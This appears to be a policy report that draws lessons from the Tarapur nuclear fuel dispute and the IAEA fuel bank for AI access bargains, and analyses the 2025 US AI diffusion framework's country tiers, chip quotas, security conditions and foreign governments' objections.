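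India's 1974 nuclear test used material from a Canadian research reactor that ran on American heavy water, not from Tarapur. But in 1970 the United States had told India not to use American materials in any explosive, as Senator John Glenn recalled in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Fuel deliveries to Tarapur began to run late. In January 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised India's parliament that shipments would come, according to a statement to the Parliament of India (1978) that March.

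In the same month, Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, to refuse fuel to any country that had not put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards by 10 March 1980. India had accepted inspection of one power station in return for fuel, and now had to open its whole nuclear programme to keep receiving it. Rao objected that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963.

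The act let the president overrule the commission, subject to review by Congress. Carter did so for two shipments in June 1980, and Congress let the decision stand. Rao told India's upper house that only one of the shipments had arrived (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). In April 1981, American negotiators said that their law left no hope of further supplies and suggested ending the agreement by consent.

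Both governments had reasonable grievances. India's refusal to allow inspections elsewhere had not broken the fuel agreement. American senators thought India had already misused American help and an exception would encourage other countries to ask for one. The 1963 agreement did not specify which government's view should prevail if American law changed.

The fuel already delivered weakened the American position. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told the senators that Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, at least 125 times the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as significant. India maintained that it could do what it liked with the plutonium if the United States stopped supplying fuel. Rowen called this blackmail. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, cited the same danger as a reason to continue the shipments, saying that India would probably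 consider itself free of its obligations if they stopped.

In July 1982, the United States proposed that France supply the fuel and that the 1963 agreement otherwise stay the same. India accepted, although that October it was still arguing with France about whether safeguards would continue after 1993. The arrangement let the United States obey its new law while inspections at Tarapur continued.

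France supplied the station with fuel from 1983 to 1993, according to the Indian magazine Frontline, and China reportedly sent 30 tonnes in 1994–95. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reports that Russia delivered more in 2001, which the US State Department called a violation of Russia's commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India also asked the United States for fuel again, but American law still did not allow the US to supply it, according to a statement the Embassy of India (2006) published. By February 2009, the two reactors had been running at half power for many months because they lacked uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (2009).

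The end of American supply eventually reduced India's electricity generation, but India never accepted full-scope safeguards. It found other suppliers and replaced some of the enriched uranium with mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. The United States had wanted to keep India from using the plutonium in Tarapur's fuel, but the shortage gave India a reason to master plutonium technology.

An AI agreement could reduce this risk by fixing the conditions for each delivery of chips when it is made. The supplier could impose stricter terms on new chips but not on those it had already delivered, so the recipient would know what it had to do to keep those chips running. However, the supplier could not respond to every new danger by changing the terms.

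### A model withdrawn in about ninety minutes

Tarapur's fuel supply took years to fail, but customers can lose access to a hosted model in an afternoon. This happened to customers of the American AI company Anthropic in 2026.

Ordinary access to AI models is hard to use as a bargaining tool because companies sell it almost everywhere. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine. They list this as a general weakness of benefit-sharing, which may be redundant if the market would spread the benefits anyway. Access to models that developers or governments restrict is worth more in a negotiation.

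Claude Mythos Preview is one of these. It had found thousands of software weaknesses, which defenders could repair and attackers could exploit. Anthropic limited it to about 200 organisations, including the US government, under Project Glasswing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Anthropic then launched two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was less powerful and open to the public.

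On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either newer model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not immediately separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for every customer.

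The order did not name a specific concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. If the government was right about the danger, a quick shutdown was valuable, and no supplier of chips or weights could have carried one out.

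The governments and public bodies involved fared differently:

- The United States had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.
- ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Project Glasswing, but learned after the order that it would not get access.

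Some private companies did better than ENISA. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) named Dragos and Cisco among those that kept Mythos Preview. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, the order had not explicitly mentioned that version, and Anthropic did not explain how it chose who kept access. By 27 June, the US government had authorised limited access to Mythos 5 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

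For a peaceful-use bargain, the cause of the shutdown matters more than its speed. The reported concern was a fault in an American product, and no one had accused the European Union of breaking a promise. A recipient that can lose access even when it behaves well has less reason to behave well. A government in ENISA's position would have reason to look for a second supplier, as India did.

Developers also restrict models on their own initiative. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would receive the full cybersecurity functions of its GPT-6 Astra model. A government that promised such functions to its partners would need the developer's agreement or the legal power to make the developer provide them.

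### A fuel bank for computing

The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium that partly remedies unreliable supply. The reserve, at a plant in Kazakhstan, has held fuel since 2019 and has room for 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large power reactor. Donors paid for the reserve, and a country that uses it pays the market price for the fuel.

A country may buy from the bank if its supply has failed and it cannot obtain fuel on the market or from another government. It must have full-scope safeguards in force, the IAEA must have found no diversion of its declared material, and its compliance must not be in dispute before the agency's board. It does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium. Under these conditions, the bank protects a compliant country from a supplier's change of policy, but it would not have helped India in 1980, because India refused full-scope safeguards.

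A warehouse of spare chips would be a poor imitation. Uranium keeps its value as fuel for decades, whereas idle chips lose ground each year to newer ones. A better reserve would consist of running data centres in several countries, whose ordinary customers would give up part of the capacity in an emergency. The guarantee would need to specify:

- how much computing power a country could claim, and for how long;
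- which models it could run there;
- what counts as a loss of supply;
- who decides that the country has kept its promises.

Six months of computing capacity for hospitals, tax offices and other essential services would give a government time to find another supplier. That capacity would not need to cover training new models, because training can wait and carries more of the risk that safeguards are meant to control.

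The size of the reserve depends on whether countries lose supply separately or together. Suppose 20 countries each need 1,000 chips for essential services. If no more than two lose access at the same time, a reserve of 2,000 chips is enough. If one order cuts off every foreign customer, as the order of June 2026 did for two models, the reserve needs 20,000 chips. The fuel bank has the same limitation, since it holds about one reactor load for the whole world.

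Model weights would be easier to store because they do not wear out. A developer could deposit a copy with a trusted operator, which would run the model for a country that had been cut off, without letting the country download the weights. The country would keep access to a model of known quality but receive no improvements.

Either reserve would fail if the supplier's government could close it. Placing the data centres outside the United States would not be enough, because American export rules also apply to many foreign-made chips. Washington would have to agree in advance not to block supplies from the reserve to a country the checking body had found compliant, giving up some of the discretion that nuclear suppliers have guarded since the 1960s.

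### The limit that open-weight models set

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, already give governments an informal reserve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that these models trail the frontier by months, and Britain's AI Security Institute found the same in July 2026.

The lag between the best hosted models and free ones limits the value of hosted access. If the lag is six months, for example, a country that loses the best model can switch to a free one about as capable as the best model six months earlier, though it must pay to switch and find chips to run the replacement. India had no equivalent free substitute when its uranium supply stopped.

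Getting a model a few months earlier may make little difference to a ministry that uses AI to translate documents. In cybersecurity, those months give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. An early invitation to ENISA would therefore have been valuable even if a comparable open-weight model was certain to follow.

Gomes argues that restricting access may make the world less safe, because countries and companies that cannot obtain models or chips through supervised channels may turn to smugglers, unmonitored local models or suppliers outside Western rules. He prefers supervised alternatives, such as subsidised use of monitored cloud computing, and thinks chips with built-in checks could eventually allow model weights to be distributed widely.

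His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restriction increases total risk. He cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, but the case does not show how many other chips the controls kept from barred buyers. He also cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Employees' behaviour is poor evidence of how a government would respond to an export control.

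Gomes is more convincing about why open weights attract countries with little computing power. They can download a small model and adapt it to their own languages and institutions without training one from scratch. They can also remove its safeguards. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that this can be done with a few dozen examples in a few minutes. A supplier that attaches many conditions to its hosted models may therefore push a recipient towards a slightly weaker model with no conditions.

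Dependable computing power would keep more of its value as an offer, because downloading a model does not provide the chips to run it for millions of people. If the supplier rented out computing power to run models, including open-weight ones, it could see how much each customer used and stop the service after a breach. The recipient could move its models to another provider if it lost access.

Even this advantage may shrink as models become cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford's estimate that the price of using a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A country that needs only the abilities of older models therefore depends less on a supplier each year. The offer will keep its value best where demand for computing grows faster than its cost falls, or where the country needs the newest models.

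## Sorting countries and setting quantities: the 2025 diffusion framework

A supplier that decides to offer chips must still choose which countries may buy them and how many each may have. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration addressed both questions worldwide in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) ranked the framework among the administration's most ambitious economic and technological policies.

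The United States never enforced the framework and later moved to rescind it. It is still useful to anyone designing a peaceful-use bargain for AI, because it contains the country lists, quantities and security conditions that O'Keefe and Belfield do not specify.

### Why the rule covered the whole world

Since October 2022, US chip controls had rested on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries, above all China. The diffusion framework added a concern about large numbers of chips in countries that were not themselves targets. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials examine any sale that looked risky.

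BIS also had reasons to allow chip exports. Foreign companies might find useful applications that American ones would miss, and American developers might need large data centres abroad to serve their customers and keep their lead. The White House stated the commercial aim more bluntly, saying it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

The framework required a licence to export any chip above the main thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) to any country, then exempted sales that officials thought safe. Outside the embargoed countries, chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres remained exempt from the new requirement. Private companies outside those countries could also receive chips for development, manufacture or storage without a licence, if they kept records of what entered and left each site.

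### Three groups of countries

Commentators soon called the framework's three country groups "tiers", although the rule itself identified them by lists:

| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies from the group, once the buyer has signed a certificate |
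| Most other countries | Everyone on neither list, including Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a limit, and more for approved data-centre operators |
| Embargoed destinations | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS gave two criteria for the first group. The government had to have measures to stop the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the country shared with the United States. An outsider could check the first criterion by reading a country's export laws. The second is a judgement about alignment with the United States, and BIS published no scores or findings to explain why Germany met both criteria and Poland did not.

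BIS could have amended the list of countries in the first group, but the rule did not say what a country would have to do to join it. A government in the middle group could instead give Washington security assurances and join a second list, whose members would have a larger allocation of chips. That list was empty when BIS published the rule and still empty in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), last checked on 28 July 2025. By then, however, the US government had given up enforcing the framework, so governments had little reason to apply.

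A company's nationality mattered as much as its location. A data centre in Munich with a Brazilian parent company could not use the exemption for the first group. If the parent was Chinese, BIS would presume that it should refuse the sale.

Chip sales to the 18 partners had no quantity limits, but the buyer had to sign a certificate, even though the White House announced that "no restrictions" applied. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, put them to uses that US export rules prohibit, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model whose weights the framework controlled. Exporters had to file the certificate with BIS if the buyer's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

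### Small orders without a licence

An invented company in Brazil that wants AI chips can illustrate the routes open to a buyer in the middle group. The easiest was an exemption for small orders, which allowed each buyer a combined TPP of 26.9 million in a calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance was:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 chips a year

The company had to buy directly from an exporter, because the exemption did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within Brazil. It also had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit. The exporter had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days and give notice before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm with ten subsidiaries still had one allowance.

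These purchases did not count towards Brazil's national allocation. The White House expected most chip orders to fall under the exemption, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Most orders could still account for a minority of the chips, since one order for 50,000 chips equals 500 orders for 100 each. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, required them to report a separate code for these sales, so officials could have identified and totalled them from ordinary customs filings.

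### A licence and the national allocation

If the Brazilian company wanted 20,000 chips at once, the exporter would need a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for Brazil reached a combined TPP of 790 million:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 chips

This figure was a ceiling on the chips in place over the whole period from 2025 to 2027, with no new allowance each year. If Brazil used its full allocation in 2025, its buyers could then get licences only to replace chips that broke down, left the country or otherwise dropped out of the count. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the ceiling. BIS planned to set allocations for later years after an annual review with the departments of State, Energy and Defense.

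Buyers within a country would have competed for its allocation. An exporter had to attach a purchase order to its application, and a licence normally lasted one year. Both rules made it harder to reserve chips without a firm order. But BIS set nothing aside for hospitals or public bodies, so one large commercial order could have used up most of a country's share. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS promised to publish a running total for each country. It would refuse further licences once a country reached its limit.

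The Brazilian government could have as much as doubled the country's limit, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States in an agreement that it would protect the chips. The White House said such agreements would also align the partner's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. An exporter applying to exceed a country's limit was supposed to tell BIS which foreign officials to contact, which could prompt talks on an agreement.

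Every country in the middle group had the same basic allocation. India, with more than a billion people, could have as many chips under ordinary licences as Iceland, with about 400,000 people. A uniform figure is easy to publish, is hard to bargain over, and spares officials from ranking more than a hundred governments. But it reflects neither what a country needs nor how likely chips are to be diverted from it.

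### National validated end users

The company could avoid the national limit by becoming a validated end user, a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. BIS offered a national version of this status, which covered one company in one country. If the Brazilian firm also wanted to build in Chile, it would have to apply again.

An approved company had its own allocation, which rose every quarter:

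| Date | Maximum TPP for one company in one country | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The limit grew by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until the start of 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to require.

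An approved company's chips did not count towards the national allocation, and BIS could approve any number of companies in one country. Five such companies in Brazil could together have had 1.6 million H100s by 2027. The limit of 50,000 therefore applied only to chips whose owners BIS had not vetted, and the framework did not cap Brazil's total computing power.

The rule was inconsistent about what it required of the Brazilian government. Under one passage, US officials might seek assurances from that government before approving a company. Under another, approval depended on an arrangement between the US and Brazilian governments, and BIS might revoke the company's status if either government ended it. On the stricter reading, a company that met every technical requirement could still be rejected because its government had not signed an arrangement.

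### Universal validated end users

The largest route was a single approval covering data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 partners could apply, so the Brazilian firm was ineligible. It could still rent computing power from an American or Japanese company that had built a data centre in Brazil.

A company with this universal status had to keep most of its computing power in the first group of countries. If T is the combined TPP of all the advanced AI chips that the company owns, including those of its parent and subsidiaries, the limits were:

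- TPP outside the United States and the 18 partners ≤ 0.25 × T
- TPP in any one country outside that group ≤ 0.07 × T
- TPP outside the United States ≤ 0.50 × T, for American companies only

An American company with a million H100s could thus have put at most 70,000 in Brazil and 250,000 across the whole middle group. It would have needed at least four countries to reach 250,000, because three countries at 7 per cent each could hold only 210,000. Another 250,000 could have gone to partners such as Japan or Britain, and half a million would have had to stay in the United States.

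The White House estimated that 7 per cent would "likely" amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. A company would need about 2.9 million chips for 7 per cent to equal 200,000. A company with fewer than 714,000 chips could not have placed 50,000 in any one middle-group country under this status.

The percentages had the advantage that the amounts they allowed would rise automatically as companies grew, whereas the national allocation would have stayed the same until BIS revised it. They also had a purpose beyond preventing theft. A data centre in Japan that met every security condition would have posed little more risk than one in Texas, but it would still have counted towards the 50 per cent. BIS argued that some risk remains even with a vetted company in an allied country, but the White House also named keeping "frontier training at home" as an aim.

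### What an approved operator had to do

The two kinds of approved operator faced nearly the same conditions. They were much more detailed than the security standards in any of the treaty proposals, and they fell into five groups:

- **Ownership and suppliers.** The company had to be free of ties to military and intelligence end users and of influence from embargoed countries. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers.
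- **Use.** It had to prevent the use of its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance and other abuses of human rights, or by the military and intelligence bodies of embargoed countries.
- **Buildings and networks.** Its data centres had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited private assessor would certify this every year. There could be no windows in the core server areas, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or intrusion alarms with a response within 15 minutes.
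- **Staff.** It had to vet everyone with access to the data centre and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.
- **Transport and disposal.** It had to plan secure shipments, report thefts to BIS within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

An approved operator had to report twice a year how many chips of each type it had bought, moved, installed and lost at each data centre. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect its records and facilities. Companies with national status also had to provide a list of their customers and explain how they could prove that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since the delay would be longer if a chip had been moved to another continent.

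These measures resemble nuclear material accounting, but like any count of chips, they would have shown much more about where the chips were than about what they had computed. The operator had to keep usage logs, but BIS did not ask for a record of every training run. BIS relied mainly on the operator to monitor its own customers and report violations.

The security conditions would have been expensive for a new company. A firm like Microsoft or Google, which already sells cloud services to the US government, would have had much of the paperwork and many of the procedures in place. The Brazilian company would have had to create them from scratch to get a US status that BIS could withdraw. BIS gave applicants some time by delaying the most demanding requirements for buildings, networks and staff until January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule.

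### The control on model weights

The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, because a buyer with a finished model would not need the chips to train it. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights. BIS used training computation as a practical stand-in for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

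Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for companies from the first group of countries and denial for everyone else. It was stricter about weights than about chips because a single leak could be permanent.

An exemption let companies from the first group store the most advanced model weights in a middle-group country if the data centre met the security conditions. An American developer could therefore run its best model in Brazil and let Brazilian customers use it over the internet, but Brazilian companies could not obtain the weights. The framework left hosted models open to nearly everyone, rationed chips, and withheld the most advanced weights from the middle group.

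The control also applied to the weights of models this size that companies outside the United States trained on chips subject to US export rules. BIS warned cloud providers that training such a model for a customer from outside the first group was a "red flag", because the customer might take the weights home without a licence.

BIS exempted published model weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits to small companies and safety researchers currently outweighed the risks of publication. Developers could also add at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training to an open-weight model without bringing it under the control.

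The threshold for controlling closed models would rise as open models improved. BIS would stop controlling a closed model if training it had taken less computation than developers would need to match the best open-weight model. There would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one available for download. The rule therefore protected only the lead that closed models had over open ones, which Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute put at some months in 2026.

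### What each quantity could train

The size of the chip allocations can be compared with the 10²⁶ operations at which BIS began to control a model's weights. Suppose that each H100 works at 989 trillion operations per second, its rated speed with 16-bit numbers, and that training uses 40 per cent of that speed. Real training runs lose much of a chip's capacity while the chips wait for data and for each other, and 40 per cent is an assumption about how much remains. One chip then performs:

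989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million days on one chip. Dividing by the number of chips gives the time for each allocation:

| Allocation | H100s | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One year of small orders | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National allocation | 50,000 | 58.5 days |
| National allocation with a government agreement | 100,000 | 29 days |
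| One approved national company in 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days |

The table shows what the chips could do, but the law would have allowed less. Approved companies would have needed separate permission from BIS to train a model of this size in a middle-group country or for a customer from one. The certificate for small orders carried no such restriction, though BIS could have written one into an ordinary licence.

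The calculation also assumes that every chip works on the same run without interruption. A national allocation would probably have been spread over many owners and buildings, and few owners would have had enough chips in one place. But an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If training could use half of that higher speed, as the earlier calculation for MIRI's limit assumed, 50,000 chips would finish in 23 days.

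Pooling would weaken the limit on small orders most. Thirty unrelated companies could import 51,000 chips in one year without a licence and, if they connected them efficiently, finish the training run in 57 days. Connecting chips efficiently over long distances would be difficult, and exporters or officials might notice thirty buyers with a common plan. But the small-order rule capped only what each company received, not the national total.

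A single company could also accumulate chips from its yearly allowance. If it received 1,700 chips every January and ran them all continuously, it would have 5,100 in the third year and finish after about 2.6 years.

Newer chips make less difference than one might expect, because BIS set the limits in TPP and not in numbers of chips. A chip twice as powerful as the H100 uses up twice as much of the allocation. For training with 16-bit numbers, the time depends only on the allocation and on the share of the chips' speed that training uses:

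days = 10²⁶ ÷ (TPP ÷ 16 × 10¹² × share used × 86,400)

For 790 million TPP and a share of 40 per cent, this again gives about 58.6 days, whichever chip the country buys. Newer chips would help mainly if their faster memory and connections raised that share. At 60 per cent, the run would take 39 days.

### Whether the limits matched the risk

The limits look well chosen if the purpose was to keep the largest training runs in the United States and its partners. Belfield projects that the largest runs will grow about 3.7-fold a year from 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, which implies about 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 2027. A country using its full national allocation of 50,000 chips would need six years to complete a run of that size. An approved company with 320,000 chips would need about 11 months. If a leading developer took three months, the approved company would take nearly four times as long,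 a gap equal to about one year of growth at Belfield's rate. This fits BIS's stated aim of keeping these companies a generation behind.

The limits are much less suitable if their purpose was to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. BIS wrote that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level after three years with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,700 H100s could perform in 64 days. A university could buy that many chips in one year without a licence.

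Both results depend on trends that may not last. To delay a fixed danger, BIS would have had to lower the allowances every year, just as MIRI would have to lower its 16-chip threshold. Instead, BIS published a schedule that raised the allowances for approved companies. The agency argued in its defence that a delay would give governments and developers time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread.

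The framework also measured the risk of diversion only crudely. It distinguished carefully between buyers with and without security measures, but it distinguished between middle-group countries only through the government agreements. A company in a country with strict export controls and one in a known smuggling hub could each buy 1,700 chips a year with only a signed statement. BIS could examine licence applications from the smuggling hub more closely, but small orders needed no application.

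### How the design compares with the nuclear bargain

The diffusion framework used several of the tools of nuclear supply without the treaty that accompanies them:

| Feature | Nuclear arrangement | Diffusion framework |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional supply | Exports only under safeguards | Larger quantities only for buyers who accept security conditions |
| Approved facilities | Inspectors account for material at declared sites | BIS approves data centres and receives counts of their chips |
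| A right to the technology | Article IV recognises one | None |
| A pledge by the state | Members renounce nuclear weapons | None for the basic allocation; security assurances for a larger one |
| Independent checks | The IAEA | Private assessors and BIS itself |
| Quantities | Article IV sets none | Published for every country and approved company |

The most important difference is that no country would have given up a kind of AI development in return for chips, whereas members of the NPT give up nuclear weapons. Brazil would have received its 50,000 chips without promising anything, and could have used them for any AI development that US rules did not already prohibit. To double that allocation, its government would have had to agree to help protect American technology. Most of the framework's obligations fell on companies.

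This made the framework quicker to set up than a treaty, since BIS could issue it without negotiating with anyone, but it also limited what the United States could gain. In Verdier's terms, the basic allocation was a general offer and the government agreements were side deals, but governments received the general offer without agreeing to any restraint in return. Its main effects would have been to keep most chips with companies that BIS had vetted and to give governments a reason to negotiate for more.

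The framework improved on the nuclear bargain by setting explicit quantities. Article IV leaves suppliers to decide how much to share, whereas under the framework a buyer in Brazil could look up how many chips were available and how many remained. Every middle-group country started from the same figure, so the United States could not quietly offer one a better basic allocation than its neighbour, as it did with the terms of its nuclear agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

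The published figures still did not entitle buyers to those quantities. BIS promised only to presume approval, planned to reconsider the quantities every year after 2027, and could amend the rule without any buyer's consent. It also judged whether an operator had met the conditions. The private assessors who certified data centres needed accreditation from a US government programme, and their certificates covered only security. If BIS had revoked the Brazilian company's status, neither the company nor its government could have asked an international body to find that the company had kept the rules.

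## Objections from countries outside the top tier

Governments began objecting to the diffusion framework on the day the White House announced it. Many were allies or partners of the United States, and they asked why Washington trusted them less than their neighbours. Such complaints matter for any AI bargain, because a country that thinks the terms are unfair has less reason to keep its promises.

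### The European Union and Poland

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, objected to the rule on 13 January 2025 in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. It was concerned that the rule placed limits on chip sales to "selected EU Member States and their companies", and wanted the whole EU to be able to buy advanced chips "without limitations". It argued that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was "not a security risk".

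The top tier included ten of the EU's 27 members, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen left out, which include Austria, Greece, Poland and Portugal. Members of the Parliament argued that the division endangered the EU's common approach to AI and its single market. EU authorities also feared for their plans to train AI models on European supercomputers, according to Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

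The Commission tried to keep the member states together. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported that in February it was coordinating a single response to the new Trump administration and wanted to hear about any bilateral talks. A country that negotiated its own entry to the top tier would have had less reason to help the others.

The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025) records that Wiśniewski raised the US AI chip export restrictions with the American ambassador on 15 January and that the US side promised further consultations. A critic quoted in PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* was blunter, calling Poland's listing "unjustified" and saying the US administration did not understand that it had "a loyal ally".

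Two months later, Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister for digital affairs, said the Biden administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for putting Poland in the second tier, according to a news report carried by Froggyweb. He saw "a big chance" that Poland would move up and described talks with the Trump administration as very constructive.

### Switzerland, India, Israel and the Gulf

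Switzerland objected largely on behalf of its researchers. The rule dismayed the country's federal institutes of technology, and Economics Minister Guy Parmelin said he would try to overturn it, according to Swissinfo. Swiss economic officials opened talks with the United States to keep the rule from hindering research or innovation. They also pointed out, Swissinfo reported, that American companies such as Google run research centres in Switzerland that use many of these chips. Switzerland later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, Swissinfo learned from a disclosure required by US law.

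India and Israel complained that the United States had left them out of the most favoured group, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. India also had a practical grievance. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the national allocation of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s would cover much of commercial demand in most countries, but they expected India to reach it quickly.

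The Gulf states' dispute with Washington was older. The United States had required licences for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and their neighbours since 2023, and it was slow to decide on applications. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recount that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. The licensing delays frustrated both Microsoft and the Emiratis. The Gulf states later got chips through separate deals with the Trump administration.

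### Malaysia and Singapore under the 2026 rule

The framework put Malaysia and Singapore in the middle group, but a later rule affected them more directly. In November 2026, BIS rescinded the framework and introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries already needed such licences. The Commerce Department cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason for adding the five.

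Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded that most chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but buyers there used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong said his government knew exactly where those chips were and offered to help American officials check them. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reported that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure.

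Malaysia first asked what the rule required, and two days after the announcement it was still waiting for official notice from Washington before instructing 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later, Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said that Malaysia would comply. But Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of the importers, The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported.

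Singapore was investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company suspected of making false declarations about servers, but Teo said that the American manufacturer Supermicro had given very little help. Recipient governments can't do much to stop diversion if American companies don't share their sales records. Nuclear trade handles this better because states report international transfers of nuclear material to the IAEA.

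### What companies told Washington

The public docket for the framework lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Trade associations that responded included the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, and DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which argued that the United States and the EU could win the technology race only together. The European, Polish and Swiss governments also made their case in statements and direct talks.

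Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" (Clarke, *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions*). Oracle, the software and cloud company, wanted American companies to "flood the zone" with their products, with few restrictions. Google and OpenAI also criticized the rule (Export Compliance Daily, *Chip industry group urges BIS to revisit burdensome AI diffusion rule*, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they "couldn’t necessarily count on us" for AI.

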